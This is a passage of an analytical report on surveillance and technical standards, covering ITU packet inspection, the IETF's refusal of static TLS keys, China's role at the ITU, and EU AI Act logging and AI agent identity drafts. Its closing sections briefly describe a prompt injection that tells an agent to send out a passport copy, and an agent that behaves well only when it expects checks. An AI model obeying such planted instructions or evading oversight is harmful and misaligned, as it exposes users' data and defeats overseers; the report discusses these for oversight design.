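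The objection delayed the text, but the ITU's four-yearly assembly approved it in Dubai that November. The approved version has a section on "Inspection of encrypted traffic". Techdirt's *ITU Approves Deep Packet Inspection Standard Behind Closed Doors* quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American campaign group, explaining that such inspection is an option when the decryption key is available locally. Static TLS keys would make it available. Alissa Cooper of CDT, who co-wrote the IETF's privacy guidance the following year, complained in CIO's *ITU packet inspection standard raises privacy concerns, says CDT* that the text barely acknowledged any risk to privacy.

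According to Out-Law, an ITU spokesman replied that the standard concerned "the identification of the application used rather than the inspection of users content". This is hard to reconcile with the draft's example of finding one user's file. A better defence is that the standard is voluntary and operators could already buy inspection equipment, but a common specification makes such equipment easier to buy and easier for a government to require.

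Outsiders saw the draft only because someone leaked it. In a 2012 discussion on NANOG's mailing list for network operators, a consultant with access through an ITU member objected to the charge of secrecy because all participants could read the drafts. Another engineer pointed out that most people on the list could not read them. The ITU has continued the work, and in August 2019 it published Y.2775, an architecture for packet inspection in future networks.

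### What made refusal possible

Open documents helped the opponents in London. Anyone could read the static-key proposal, and cryptographers outside the delegations found its weak points within weeks. But openness alone doesn't stop a text, since Y.2770 was adopted even though governments could always read the draft and it had leaked to the public.

The lack of state votes also mattered, although governments do not always favour surveillance. Germany opposed Y.2770, while a British agency supported the banks. The agency's staff counted as individuals among engineers in London, whereas governments made the decision in Dubai. Individual participation does not guarantee refusal, since the room in Prague split evenly. That split was enough to stop the banks because they needed consensus to add static keys to TLS 1.3. If the draft had already included static keys, the privacy advocates would have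 needed consensus to remove them.

Implementers could block only one of the two designs by declining to support it. The opt-in version of 2018 needed changes to the client, so browser makers could have made it useless on the public web by not adding them. The static key needs changes only at the server. A browser could detect it by remembering each server's public numbers, but its makers would have to add that check.

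### Whether refusal only moves the work

Some engineers argued in Washington in 1999 that somebody would build wiretapping functions anyway, and that the technology's designers would do it best. Later events partly support their argument. ETSI's interception committee and 3GPP wrote the telephone specifications, and ETSI published the static-key variant. Both bodies are harder for outsiders to enter than the IETF. An American interception standard left out authentication on the channels that carry tapped calls, an omission that IETF reviewers might well have caught. Proposers also have an advantage because they need only one body to accept a text, while opponents have to follow them to each new venue, as critics of New IP had to do at ETSI.

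But the banks got less from the second venue than they had asked of the first. They wanted the access built into TLS, where every supplier would have supported it and a website's visitors could not have told a monitored connection from a normal one. They got a separate specification, under a name that no longer includes TLS, which a company has to switch on. That seems to me a substantial gain for ordinary users, and companies lost little, since those that own both ends of a connection have other ways to read their traffic. NIST's cybersecurity centre, which had started a project on the static-key design by 2017, has since published a guide showing several of these ways. It is hard to know how many companies use ETSI's variant, because clients connect to it normally.

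The argument for refusal is weaker where the second body controls the equipment that everyone has to use. In October 2022 an ETSI industry group published a report on implementing the EU Council's resolution on encryption, in which governments had asked for lawful access to encrypted data. The design in 3GPP's July 2026 study of encrypted services avoids ordinary forward secrecy, so it would give mobile operators much the same access that the IETF refused to give the banks. It is also harder for a phone user to avoid 3GPP's standards than for a bank's customer to change banks.

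## How much influence states and companies have had

People who argue about who controls technical standards often confuse four things: the contributions a country or company submits, the posts its people hold, the standards committees approve, and the standards anyone uses. A country can lead on one and trail on another. Data on China's role in the ITU are good for contributions and posts, patchy for approvals, and almost absent for use, which matters most to the people under surveillance.

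### Contributions

The newest counts are in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *情報通信分野のデジュール標準に関する動向調査* (2026), a survey of formal telecommunications standards that draws on the ITU's own document lists. It gives these figures for ITU-T's study groups in 2025:

| Country | Contributions | Rapporteurs | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,891 | 48 | 1,560 |
| South Korea | 525 | 23 | 239 |
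| India | 225 | 4 | 109 |
| United States | 186 | 7 | 61 |
| Germany | 162 | 11 | 14 |
| Japan | 160 | 15 | 52 |
| All countries | 4,033 | 152 | 2,286 |

China's share of contributions was 47 per cent, about the same as in 2022 to 2024. China Telecom, which started the ITU's abandoned work on face recognition, signed 599 papers alone or with others, more than all of South Korea.

These totals count a contribution once for each country its signatories come from, so there were fewer than 4,033 separate contributions. They also count each subsidiary under its own country, so the 85 contributions signed by Huawei's Düsseldorf office make up more than half of Germany's total. About a quarter of China's contributions went to the study group on transmission networks, such as optical cables, which has little to do with surveillance. In Study Group 21, which handles video surveillance along with all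 other multimedia work, China submitted 321 contributions, South Korea 75, Japan 51 and the United States 17. The camera maker Dahua signed only ten contributions across all of ITU-T.

The count also doesn't measure the quality of proposals. According to *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, Chinese participants at the ITU have reportedly copied text from the internet or split one proposal into several, because China rewards companies for the number they submit. ITIF bases this on "stories", so nobody knows how much these practices inflate the count.

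### Posts

China's rise in ITU-T has been steepest in the number of posts its organisations hold. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, American organisations held 22 chair and vice-chair posts and 60 rapporteur posts in 2001 to 2004, while Chinese organisations had one vice-chair and three rapporteurs. By 2017 to 2020, American organisations had 5 chairs and vice-chairs and 16 rapporteurs, and Chinese organisations had 25 and 89. SESEC credits these figures only to "Chinese Media", but they fit the Japanese survey, which found that 110 of 308 rapporteurs were Chinese in December 2025, counting associates.

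China's share of editors is even larger, at 68 per cent overall and 78 per cent in Study Group 21. Many texts list several editors, which probably inflates the figure.

The post that gets the most attention is Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union, which Houlin Zhao of China held from 2015 to 2022. *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* (Schaefer and Pletka, 2022), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticises his public support for Huawei and for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. It also reports that Chinese professional staff rose from nine to 13, out of 365, during his tenure. His successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American. *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* (Pham, 2026) reports that she won 164 of 173 votes in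 November 2026. China's share of contributions was still 47 per cent in her third year, so that share evidently doesn't depend on having a Chinese Secretary-General.

China is less prominent at ISO. In 2021 it took part in 668 committees and subcommittees, the third-highest number, and ran 69 secretariats, the sixth-highest, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

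### Approvals

Approved standards are harder to count by country, because members from several countries usually work on a text before it passes. The available figures differ widely. ITIF cites an estimate by the European Chamber of Commerce in China and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs that China accounts for 1.8 per cent of international standards across all fields. ITIF calls this figure indicative. Schaefer and Pletka cite 830 technical specifications on wired communications that China submitted to the ITU in 2019, more than the next three countries combined, but the ITU had not necessarily approved them.

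The evidence from 3GPP is better. Schaefer and Pletka report figures from the research firm iPlytics in which Chinese companies made about 35 per cent of 5G contributions and about 35 per cent of those 3GPP approved. ITIF cites an academic study which found that 3GPP was significantly less likely to accept contributions from Chinese latecomers than from established companies. Both findings can be true because Huawei, which supplies a large part of the Chinese total, is no longer a latecomer.

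In video surveillance at the ITU, the success rate looks high, with eighteen standards completed by early 2022 against one abandoned draft.

### Three assessments of China's role

Schaefer and Pletka think China is well on the way to dominating the ITU. In their view, the Chinese government floods the process with subsidised participants and tells them how to vote. They cite reports that the government ordered companies to block consensus on a 5G coding method, against some of the companies' own interests, and that Chinese delegates had to take phones into voting booths to prove how they had voted.

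Sheehan and Feldgoise consider such cases real but rare. They read the replies of fifteen American organisations, mostly industry associations, to a request for information by NIST, the US standards agency. Only one described undue Chinese influence, and two more expressed concern about it. American standards professionals told them much the same in private. Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative, because companies may keep quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an excessive response from Washington. They also worry much more about the ITU, where governments are the main members, than about ISO. They say China can take a domestic standard through the ITU and then require it at home as an "international" one, which disadvantages foreign companies without openly breaching trade rules.

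ITIF argues that influence comes from submitting a good draft early, because later negotiation starts from it, rather than from holding posts or making many proposals. A chair can decide the order of speakers, and an expert who speaks last gets less attention, but a chair cannot make a committee accept a text. ITIF also blames American policy for some of the country's lost influence. After the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist, some American companies left standards bodies for fear of breaking the law, and others took their place.

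Carnegie's view works best for large committees, where competitors check each other's proposals, and less well for surveillance standards at the ITU. Sheehan and Feldgoise rely on committees having to reach consensus and on industry ignoring bad standards. Consensus protects those who take part, but the people being filmed usually have no one there to represent them. Industry does ignore protocols that perform badly, but a city buying cameras has no reason to reject a standard for making people easy to find.

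ITIF's point about first drafts leads to a less comforting conclusion here than the one ITIF draws. China Telecom supplied the first text on face recognition, and most editors in the multimedia group are Chinese. The companies also did not need to break any rules to get recognition-related standards through the fast route, apparently with no substantive comments. A survey that looks for manipulation would miss that kind of influence.

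### What companies and governments gain

Patents are the best-known commercial motive. A company whose patented technology becomes part of a standard can charge everyone who uses the standard. Schaefer and Pletka give an estimate of $20 billion for royalties on such 5G patents in 2020. Huawei and ZTE had filed nearly 24,000 of them, compared with fewer than 3,000 for Intel and Qualcomm. Companies decide for themselves which patents to declare essential, so these totals are a rough guide at best.

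Patents probably explain little about the ITU's surveillance requirements, which list functions without specifying the technology. A supplier gains more from a requirement that matches a product it already sells, because it can be first to claim conformity and can sell one design in many countries. These advantages matter more to Chinese camera makers as the United States and Europe restrict them, because they depend more on sales elsewhere.

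Schaefer and Pletka estimate that a company spends about $300,000 on each engineer it sends to 3GPP. China helps its companies cover this cost, and ITIF and Heritage both want the American government to offer tax relief for it.

China's government has its own reasons for paying. In October 2021 its State Council published a national standards strategy, which Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021), in *Three Takeaways From China’s New Standards Strategy*, summarise:

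- Industry should write more of China's standards, though within a system that the state still leads.
- Higher standards should force manufacturers to modernise.
- China should align 85 per cent of its domestic standards with international ones.
- Researchers and companies should receive more prizes and subsidies for standards work.
- China should promote aligned standards among the countries in the Belt and Road Initiative.

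The alignment target is ambiguous because China can meet it either by adopting other countries' standards or by getting its own accepted abroad. Sheehan and colleagues add that officials can easily manipulate what counts as alignment. China Standards 2035, an earlier research project, features prominently in Heritage's argument. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, the project's recommendations caused so much infighting in the bureaucracy that the government never fully adopted them.

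Western governments take part in standards work more for security reasons than commercial ones. The FBI, the NSA and German police forces have all contributed to published standards or requirements, whereas China takes no part in 3GPP's interception work. Through standards, European and North American agencies have probably had more influence than China on the surveillance functions in working networks.

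### Whether a surveillance standard changes what is deployed

Standards have had a fairly clear effect on lawful interception. The safe harbour in CALEA gives American carriers a strong reason to follow the listed standards, and in Greece the standardised function was in Vodafone's network before the operator had any use for it. However, legal duties in many countries shaped that design, so the standard was only partly responsible.

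Camera standards have no such legal duty behind them, and the evidence is much weaker. The usual argument, which Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital made about African states in 2019, is that governments with few technical staff adopt ITU texts as policy. This is plausible, and developing countries pay attention to the ITU. The Japanese ministry found that many of their contributions went to the group that works on smart cities, but those contributions don't show that a government later bought equipment to an ITU specification. Mozambique was the most active African country in the group that handles surveillance in 2025, with six contributions.

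Writing for Heritage, Schaefer and Pletka describe a more direct mechanism, saying that many Belt and Road deals reportedly include clauses on standards. They also point to Hikvision cameras in Africa, including thousands in South Africa. The cameras show that Chinese companies sell a lot of equipment there, but not that a standard influenced those sales. Schaefer and Pletka expect the influence to run mostly the other way, with widespread Chinese products giving governments a reason to support Chinese standards later, though they concede that there is little evidence of this at the ITU so far. Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for countries that Chinese companies had locked in through standards and found little beyond a handful of railways.

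The broadest data on surveillance exports come from Steven Feldstein, also at Carnegie. His 2019 index, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied the technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Feldstein recorded sellers and buyers, but not whether any buyer asked for conformity with a standard. The timing suggests that ITU standards had little to do with these sales. The index came out only four months after the ITU approved F.743.7, its standard for searching large amounts of surveillance video, so most of the spread that Feldstein measured happened before the approval.

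The Japanese ministry uses downloads as a rough sign of interest in a standard, and assumes that standards with few downloads are used only within the ITU's own circle. The old multimedia group did well by this measure. But the ministry attributes this to video coding, the compression methods that phones and televisions use, and the download total does not show how many people opened a surveillance text.

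Tender documents would be better evidence of influence. If cities in countries without camera rules began copying clauses from F.743.7 into their tenders, and behaviour analysis then spread faster there than in similar countries, the standard would probably be partly responsible. Heritage, Carnegie and ITIF cite no such evidence. For now, the ITU's camera standards most likely have a modest effect. They make an existing product easier to specify, compare and defend in a trade dispute, but the companies would have sold much of it anyway.

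### Who is absent

Privacy groups, small companies and most poor countries are largely missing from these committees. For its report *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) consulted widely on why they are missing. The main reason is money. Membership fees are only part of the cost, because a single standard can take years and delegates may travel for many weeks a year. Large companies can follow hundreds of standards at once, while a civil society group may struggle to follow one.

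Closed documents make travel costs a bigger barrier, because outsiders can't tell from a title whether a meeting is worth the fare. The membership rules of the ITU, ISO and IEC exclude some people who could afford to attend. Most detailed ITU drafting takes place without interpretation, so delegates need fluent technical English.

Even at the IETF, where anyone can take part, almost 39 per cent of participants came from the United States in data from 2021. One estimate is that women make up 15 per cent of IETF participants, compared with 27 per cent in ITU-T study groups. A researcher who studied human rights advocates at the IETF described a culture of "rugged masculinity" that put off women, people from poorer regions and the advocates themselves.

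### The UN human rights office's recommendations

OHCHR drew legal conclusions as well as practical ones. States must not propose or support standards that would probably lead to arbitrary interference with privacy, and must not require companies to apply standards that undermine human rights. If a committee adopts a standard that conflicts with a state's human rights obligations, the state has to disregard it. Its other main recommendations are:

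- Governments should include human rights experts in their delegations and help civil society take part independently.
- Standards bodies should screen proposals for high risks to human rights from the beginning, and monitor the effects of standards once they are in use.
- They should publish drafts, minutes and participants' names, and reduce or waive fees.
- Companies should assess the effects on human rights of the standards they propose.

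Early screening might have made a real difference to the face recognition draft, which European governments challenged late. But the ITU's existing list of sensitive topics did not keep its recognition standards off the fast route, and another checklist may achieve little if the proposers' colleagues fill it in. OHCHR also overstates the ITU's safeguards when it writes that ITU standards need consensus among member states, since a standard on the fast route can pass after four weeks without comment.

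The report isn't binding, and the response has mostly been more meetings and studies. The Czech Republic (2023) sent it to the ITU's governing council for information. The UN Human Rights Council took note of it "with appreciation". In October 2024 the ITU's standardisation assembly in New Delhi adopted eight new resolutions on subjects including AI, the metaverse and locating emergency callers, but none has human rights in its title.

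In May 2025 the ITU's standardisation advisory group asked for a comparison of how other bodies handle human rights, to be done within the existing budget. The secretariat's report, *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025), describes many standards processes as effectively "pay-to-play" and finds little evidence that anyone uses the existing guidance on human rights. Some experts avoid the subject as "too political", though the secretariat thinks they are mostly unsure how to turn a right into an engineering requirement.

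Two European practices in the ITU's comparison go further than general commitments. ETSI was preparing to ask participants, at three stages of a standard's development, whether the work might affect human rights, and to recommend expert advice if so. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, give four organisations representing workers, consumers, the environment and small businesses a formal right to comment on drafts, and the EU funds them. This seems the more promising model because it helps with the cost of taking part as well as granting the right to do so, although none of the four specialises in civil liberties.

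OHCHR's second study, *Making technical standards work for humanity* (2025), proposes building blocks that each standards body can adapt. In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the ITU stated jointly in Seoul that standards should take account of human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The European Commission, OHCHR and the ITU held a seminar on the subject in April 2026. About 100 people attended live, according to IEEE Europe's *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation* (2026).

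In November 2026, 179 member states met in Doha for the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists AI, resilience, connectivity and space communications among the areas of agreement. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments also agreed to advance AI standards over the next four years.

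## Standards for logging and identifying AI systems

When governments agreed in Doha in November 2026 to advance AI standards, committees were already drafting standards that would create new records about people. Logging standards specify what an AI system must record about its own operation. Identity standards give AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with little human supervision) credentials that show which agent acted and for whom.

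### Why overseers want records

If an AI system wrongly rejects a benefit claim or deletes a company's files, an investigator needs to know which system acted, which version was running, what information it had received and whether anyone approved the action. With ordinary software, an engineer can often work this out later from the code. An AI model's code explains much less, and the same request may produce a different result the next day, so the investigator depends more on what the system recorded at the time.

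Agents also make it harder to tell who did something. If an agent reads email, calls other programs and spends money under an employee's login, the company's records would show only the employee. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a project that NIST is considering to help companies tell agents from people. They also want to link each agent to a specific user, so that someone remains accountable for its actions.

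Logs of AI systems describe people as well as machines, because a system's input is often someone's face, job application or question, and its output is often a decision about that person. A complete log of a personal assistant would record much of its user's daily life.

### The AI Act's duties on logs and oversight

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, track its performance after sale, and monitor its everyday operation.

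The Act calls the organisation that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*; activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). The Act sets no fixed maximum, but the period must suit the system's purpose.

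According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 21 Cooperation with Competent Authorities*, an authority that checks compliance can get a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. The authority must treat the logs as confidential, but Article 21 does not require a court order.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. A log of these interventions would show whether human oversight worked in practice, but it would also record how often each employee overruled the machine. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

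### The log of a face recognition system

The Act has its most detailed logging rule for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
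- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The number of people in such a log depends mostly on the database. If police compare a crowd with a watchlist of 200 wanted people, the log will hold a few faces, perhaps including some innocent people who resemble a suspect. If they compare the same crowd with a country's identity card photographs, the log could hold almost everyone present. The Act limits this second use by barring police from searching recorded footage in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person.

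Police need approval from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, to run a targeted search of recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The first identification of a potential suspect is exempt if it rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

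Two competent people must separately confirm a remote identification match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments are most likely to use remote identification in these fields. The logging rule refers to the people who make this double check, so it is unclear whom the log has to name when the exception applies.

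### Who is writing the logging standards

The EU AI Act describes what logs are for but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which is writing harmonised standards for the Act at the European Commission's request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging for all kinds of AI systems. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its content and adds what the EU AI Act requires.

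| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | A working group of SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI | JTC 21's working group on foundational and societal aspects |
| Start of work or consultation | New project in March 2024 | Consultation of national bodies from 28 May 2026 |
| Status in June 2026 | Final draft | Under consultation |
| Planned European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

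The dates come from Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 24970* and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* and *prEN 18229-1*. The status comes from Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). National bodies from around the world take part in SC 42, so some of the text behind a European legal duty comes from a committee that Europe does not control.

*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the ISO/IEC draft of late 2025. Under the draft, a system logs entries during routine operation, when automated checks run, and when a person intervenes. The entries record errors and how the system handled them, times, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. The draft sets no fixed format. Organisations decide who may read, write and delete the logs, and should store long-term only those they need for legal or regulatory purposes. They can share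 logs with third parties that have permission and can store and delete them securely.

The European draft is more specific about what logs are for. It defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's behaviour to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition concerns the system, as do most of the draft's example events, such as changes in sensor values, accuracy or security status. A provider could cite the definition to argue that log entries about users are unnecessary.

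But the draft's retention rule could work against privacy. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take years for a system used in asylum decisions. The draft also defines "operational use" of a biometric system as a continuous period of activity. A camera network that never stops might therefore log a single start time, which would not help an auditor much.

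Outsiders can buy the European draft and comment through their national standards body, so it is easier to track than an ITU text. The membership of the committee, JTC 21, is still a concern. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission met with a complainant in January 2025 to discuss the committee's mix of experts and the transparency rules of CEN and CENELEC.

### What the delay to 2027 and 2028 changes

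The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, policing and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It gives delays in the voluntary technical process of writing standards as one of the main reasons.

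The amendment gives people who want privacy limits in the standards more time to ask for them, but it also gives providers longer to put systems on the market without the required logs. A system already on the market by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider can keep selling units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A police force that buys a face recognition system in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years without the Act's log or its rule on authorising searches, although the Act's prohibitions would still apply.

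CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if it passes its consultation. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. If the logging draft takes this route, a privacy group could make a convincing objection to an identity field and still see the field published. Companies would have built their logging around the first version before the second appeared.

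The measure may be reasonable for a standard on quality management, but it is harder to justify for one that determines what companies store about people. JTC 21's quality management standard, EN 18286, took effect in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Drafts on transparency and human oversight are still in progress.

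### Agent identity at the ITU

In June 2026 the ITU's security group, Study Group 17, set up a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Focus groups prepare material for later standards but cannot approve standards. ITU (2026) lists Debora Comparin of Thales, a French company that sells identity technology, as chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as vice-chair. By the time the ITU launched the group on 9 July, Amir Banifatemi was co-chair, according to *New ITU focus group aims to make agentic AI trustworthy and accountable* (Tanner, 2026). The first meeting was planned for Paris in the autumn.

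Anyone from an ITU member country can join free of charge, which removes the fee that keeps many civil society groups out of study groups. The terms of reference from the ITU exclude AI governance, the communication protocols that agents use, and the content of national digital identity schemes. An annex suggests possible studies:

- how to prove that a person has delegated a task to an agent;
- how agents could identify themselves when paying, taking account of work by Mastercard and Visa;
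- which audit trails human overseers need;
- how to describe an agent's normal behaviour, detect deviations and infer its intent from a sequence of actions.

The study of behaviour needs the closest attention because a personal agent's behaviour is mostly its owner's behaviour. A shared format for "behavioural trust signals" would help a bank notice an agent that suddenly starts moving money at night, which may mean a thief controls it. But the same format would also let organisations exchange profiles of people. The ITU's video search standard similarly treats recurring routes as something to analyse. The exclusion of AI governance makes the profiling risk harder to address, because the group could define what to record and leave the rules on its use to someone else.

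Study Group 17 had 25 work items on AI agents after its June meeting, 17 of them new, according to the ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). They include a common data model for agent identity, which would link an agent to the person or organisation that controls it. South Korean members accounted for about 78 of the meeting's 221 contributions, Chinese members for about 73, British members for about 18 and American members for one.

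### Agent identity at NIST and the IETF

IDMWORKS, an identity consultancy, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, partly to promote American leadership in international standards bodies. NIST's concept paper on agent identity received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST plans a demonstration project.

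Booth and colleagues propose reusing existing standards, several of them from the IETF. The most important is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The service issues a token, a piece of data that indicates what the program may do, and checks it with each request. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced to connect AI models to outside tools, already follows the IETF's draft of OAuth 2.1. Another IETF standard, SCIM, could create and cancel agents' identities across many systems.

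OAuth does not need to tell every service who the person is. The concept paper's logging goals go further, as Booth and colleagues ask how agents could record their actions and intent so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed, and how to tie each action to a human authorisation. They also want to track where users' prompts and other inputs came from.

The project covers only agents inside companies and public agencies, where an employer already controls accounts and can tell its staff about monitoring. It may cover personal and public-facing agents later, but other projects could easily copy the design before then. The design's link to a named user is ordinary in an office but would be much more intrusive in a private person's assistant.

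The ITU has written to ask the IETF to work with it on a common set of identity standards for agents and humans, and to consider aligning the two organisations' leadership. It requested an answer by 31 August 2026. The IETF closely guarded control of its protocols during the New IP dispute, so it may well prefer to extend OAuth itself. In July the ITU also invited the OpenID Foundation, whose sign-in standard builds on OAuth, to join the focus group (ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026)).

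### An example: an agent books a journey

A woman in Porto tells the AI agent on her phone: "Get me to the Madrid clinic by nine on Tuesday, under €300, and don't use the joint account." The agent reads the clinic's email and her calendar, finds a flight and a hotel, asks her to approve €279, and pays. A log that followed the drafts and proposals closely might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to an overseer | What it reveals about her |
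|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Agent 7F3, version 4.1, 14:02 | Shows which system acted | When she uses it |
| User | Her account name | Shows who gave authority | Links every other entry to her |
| Instruction | Her full sentence | Shows whether the agent obeyed | A medical visit she may be hiding from her partner |
| Sources read | Clinic email, calendar | Shows whether something misled the agent | Her diagnosis, perhaps, and her appointments |
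| Actions | Flight search, two bookings | Shows what the agent did | Where she will sleep on Monday |
| Approval | €279, approved at 14:06 | Shows whether it kept to her limit | What she can spend |
| Errors | First card declined | Helps to find faults | Possible money trouble |
| Behaviour | Unusual destination | May show that a thief controls the agent | Her normal habits |

The company that runs the agent could read everything in the table. The airline, hotel and payment company would have their own records of the flight, room and payment, so the agent's log mostly adds her reasons for the journey. If she used a work account, her employer might read the log too. Police could ask for it under ordinary criminal law, and an intruder could steal it.

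The AI Act's logging rules probably would not apply, because booking a journey is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The company would choose what to keep, within data protection law. But a supplier that builds one logging system for all its products may well make all of them meet the high-risk rules, just as equipment makers tend to support most interception requirements for every market.

Three measures would reduce what the log reveals, at different costs to the overseer.

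| Measure | What the company holds | What a thief gets from the company | Cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All eight fields | The clinic, the dates and her wish for secrecy | None |
| Data minimisation | Agent, version, time, type of action, limit, result | Evidence that some user bought travel | Cannot check the instruction without her help |
| Local storage | A fingerprint of the log; the full log stays on her phone | Almost nothing | Depends on her phone and her consent |
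| Access by warrant | The full log, encrypted, with the key held by someone else | Unreadable data, unless the key is stolen too | Delay, and no search for patterns across users |

With data minimisation, the company could replace her name with a new random identifier for each task. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be temporary or fixed. If the identifier were temporary, no one could link the Madrid trip to her next one without a separate file that matches identifiers to customers.

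A log stored on a user's phone needs protection against changes. The phone could compute a cryptographic hash of each entry and send only the hash to the company. If the user later complained that the agent had ignored her limit, she would show the entry, and the company would hash it again and compare the two hashes. Someone could guess a short entry by hashing thousands of likely sentences and looking for a match, so the phone would have to add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. This method doesn't reveal actions that the agent never recorded.

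Requiring a warrant for access protects her from curious staff and, if someone else holds the key, from many thieves. This protection depends on the country's courts or whatever body issues warrants there. A sensible design would combine the measures by keeping a minimal log at the company and the full text on the phone, and deleting both after a short time.

### The earlier cases as tests

Companies that sell identity systems and AI services play a large part in this work, as camera makers did in the ITU's video surveillance group. Outsiders have more chance to take part than they did with China Telecom's face recognition draft, because the focus group is free to join and there are European consultations. They have less chance once the focus group hands its results to Study Group 17, whose regular meetings are restricted, although its chair can invite experts.

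The ITU has marked the data model for agent identity for its slow approval route, as it has most of its planned Recommendations on agents. At the June meeting, the slow route led to ten approvals and one refusal, of guidelines on digital watermarking, so it can stop a text. A framework for managing agents' identities with decentralised systems, in which no single organisation issues the credentials, is listed on the fast route, although it raises similar questions about identification. Governments can still ask for a change of route. In Europe, skipping the formal vote would remove a chance for national bodies to reject a text after seeing how the committee had dealt with their comments.

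The logging drafts do worse than the interception standards at limiting who may read the records. The 3GPP requirements tie every interception to one warrant and limit it to the services the warrant specifies, while the draft ISO/IEC standard lets each organisation set its own access rules. Authorities that check compliance with the AI Act need only make a reasoned request to obtain the records, and the 2026 amendment routes requests from bodies that protect fundamental rights through those authorities. Those bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

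Interception standards require taps to stay secret, even from AI systems that are not authorised to detect them. The AI Act, by contrast, generally requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. Police use falls under a separate directive, which lets governments delay or restrict this information. The Act's articles on logs give access to providers, deployers and authorities, but not to the people affected. A job applicant rejected by a system would have to use data protection law to request the log entries about her.

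### Where the comparison with surveillance fails

Unlike a wiretap, which observes a person, an AI log mainly records what a machine does. A record that version 4.1 exceeded a spending limit, for example, invades nobody's privacy. The duty to be open applies to the people in the record, but there are good reasons to hide some checks from the AI system, since an agent that could predict which actions its overseers examine might behave well only when it expected to be checked.

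People recorded in an AI agent's log may want the log to exist, whereas the target of a wiretap rarely benefits from the recording. If an agent paid for a traveller's hotel twice, she would need the log to get her money back, and the company running the agent might prefer to lose it.

The warrant model also fits AI safety poorly, because a warrant starts from a suspect. If a travel-booking agent pays the wrong account in one booking out of 10,000, a person who books ten trips a year would probably never notice, but a company that handles a million bookings would have about 100 cases. Finding the fault requires searching many users' logs before anyone has a reason to suspect a particular entry. This search needs only the approved amount, the payment and the recipient, not the instruction or the traveller's name.

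Investigating other faults can require private text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, for example telling any agent that reads it to send a passport copy to a certain address. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to prevent these attacks and limit the damage. An investigator has to see the text that misled the agent. If it was on a hotel's public website, reading it doesn't affect the traveller's privacy. If it was in an email, the investigator may have to read her correspondence, and it would be reasonable to require her consent or a specific legal order.

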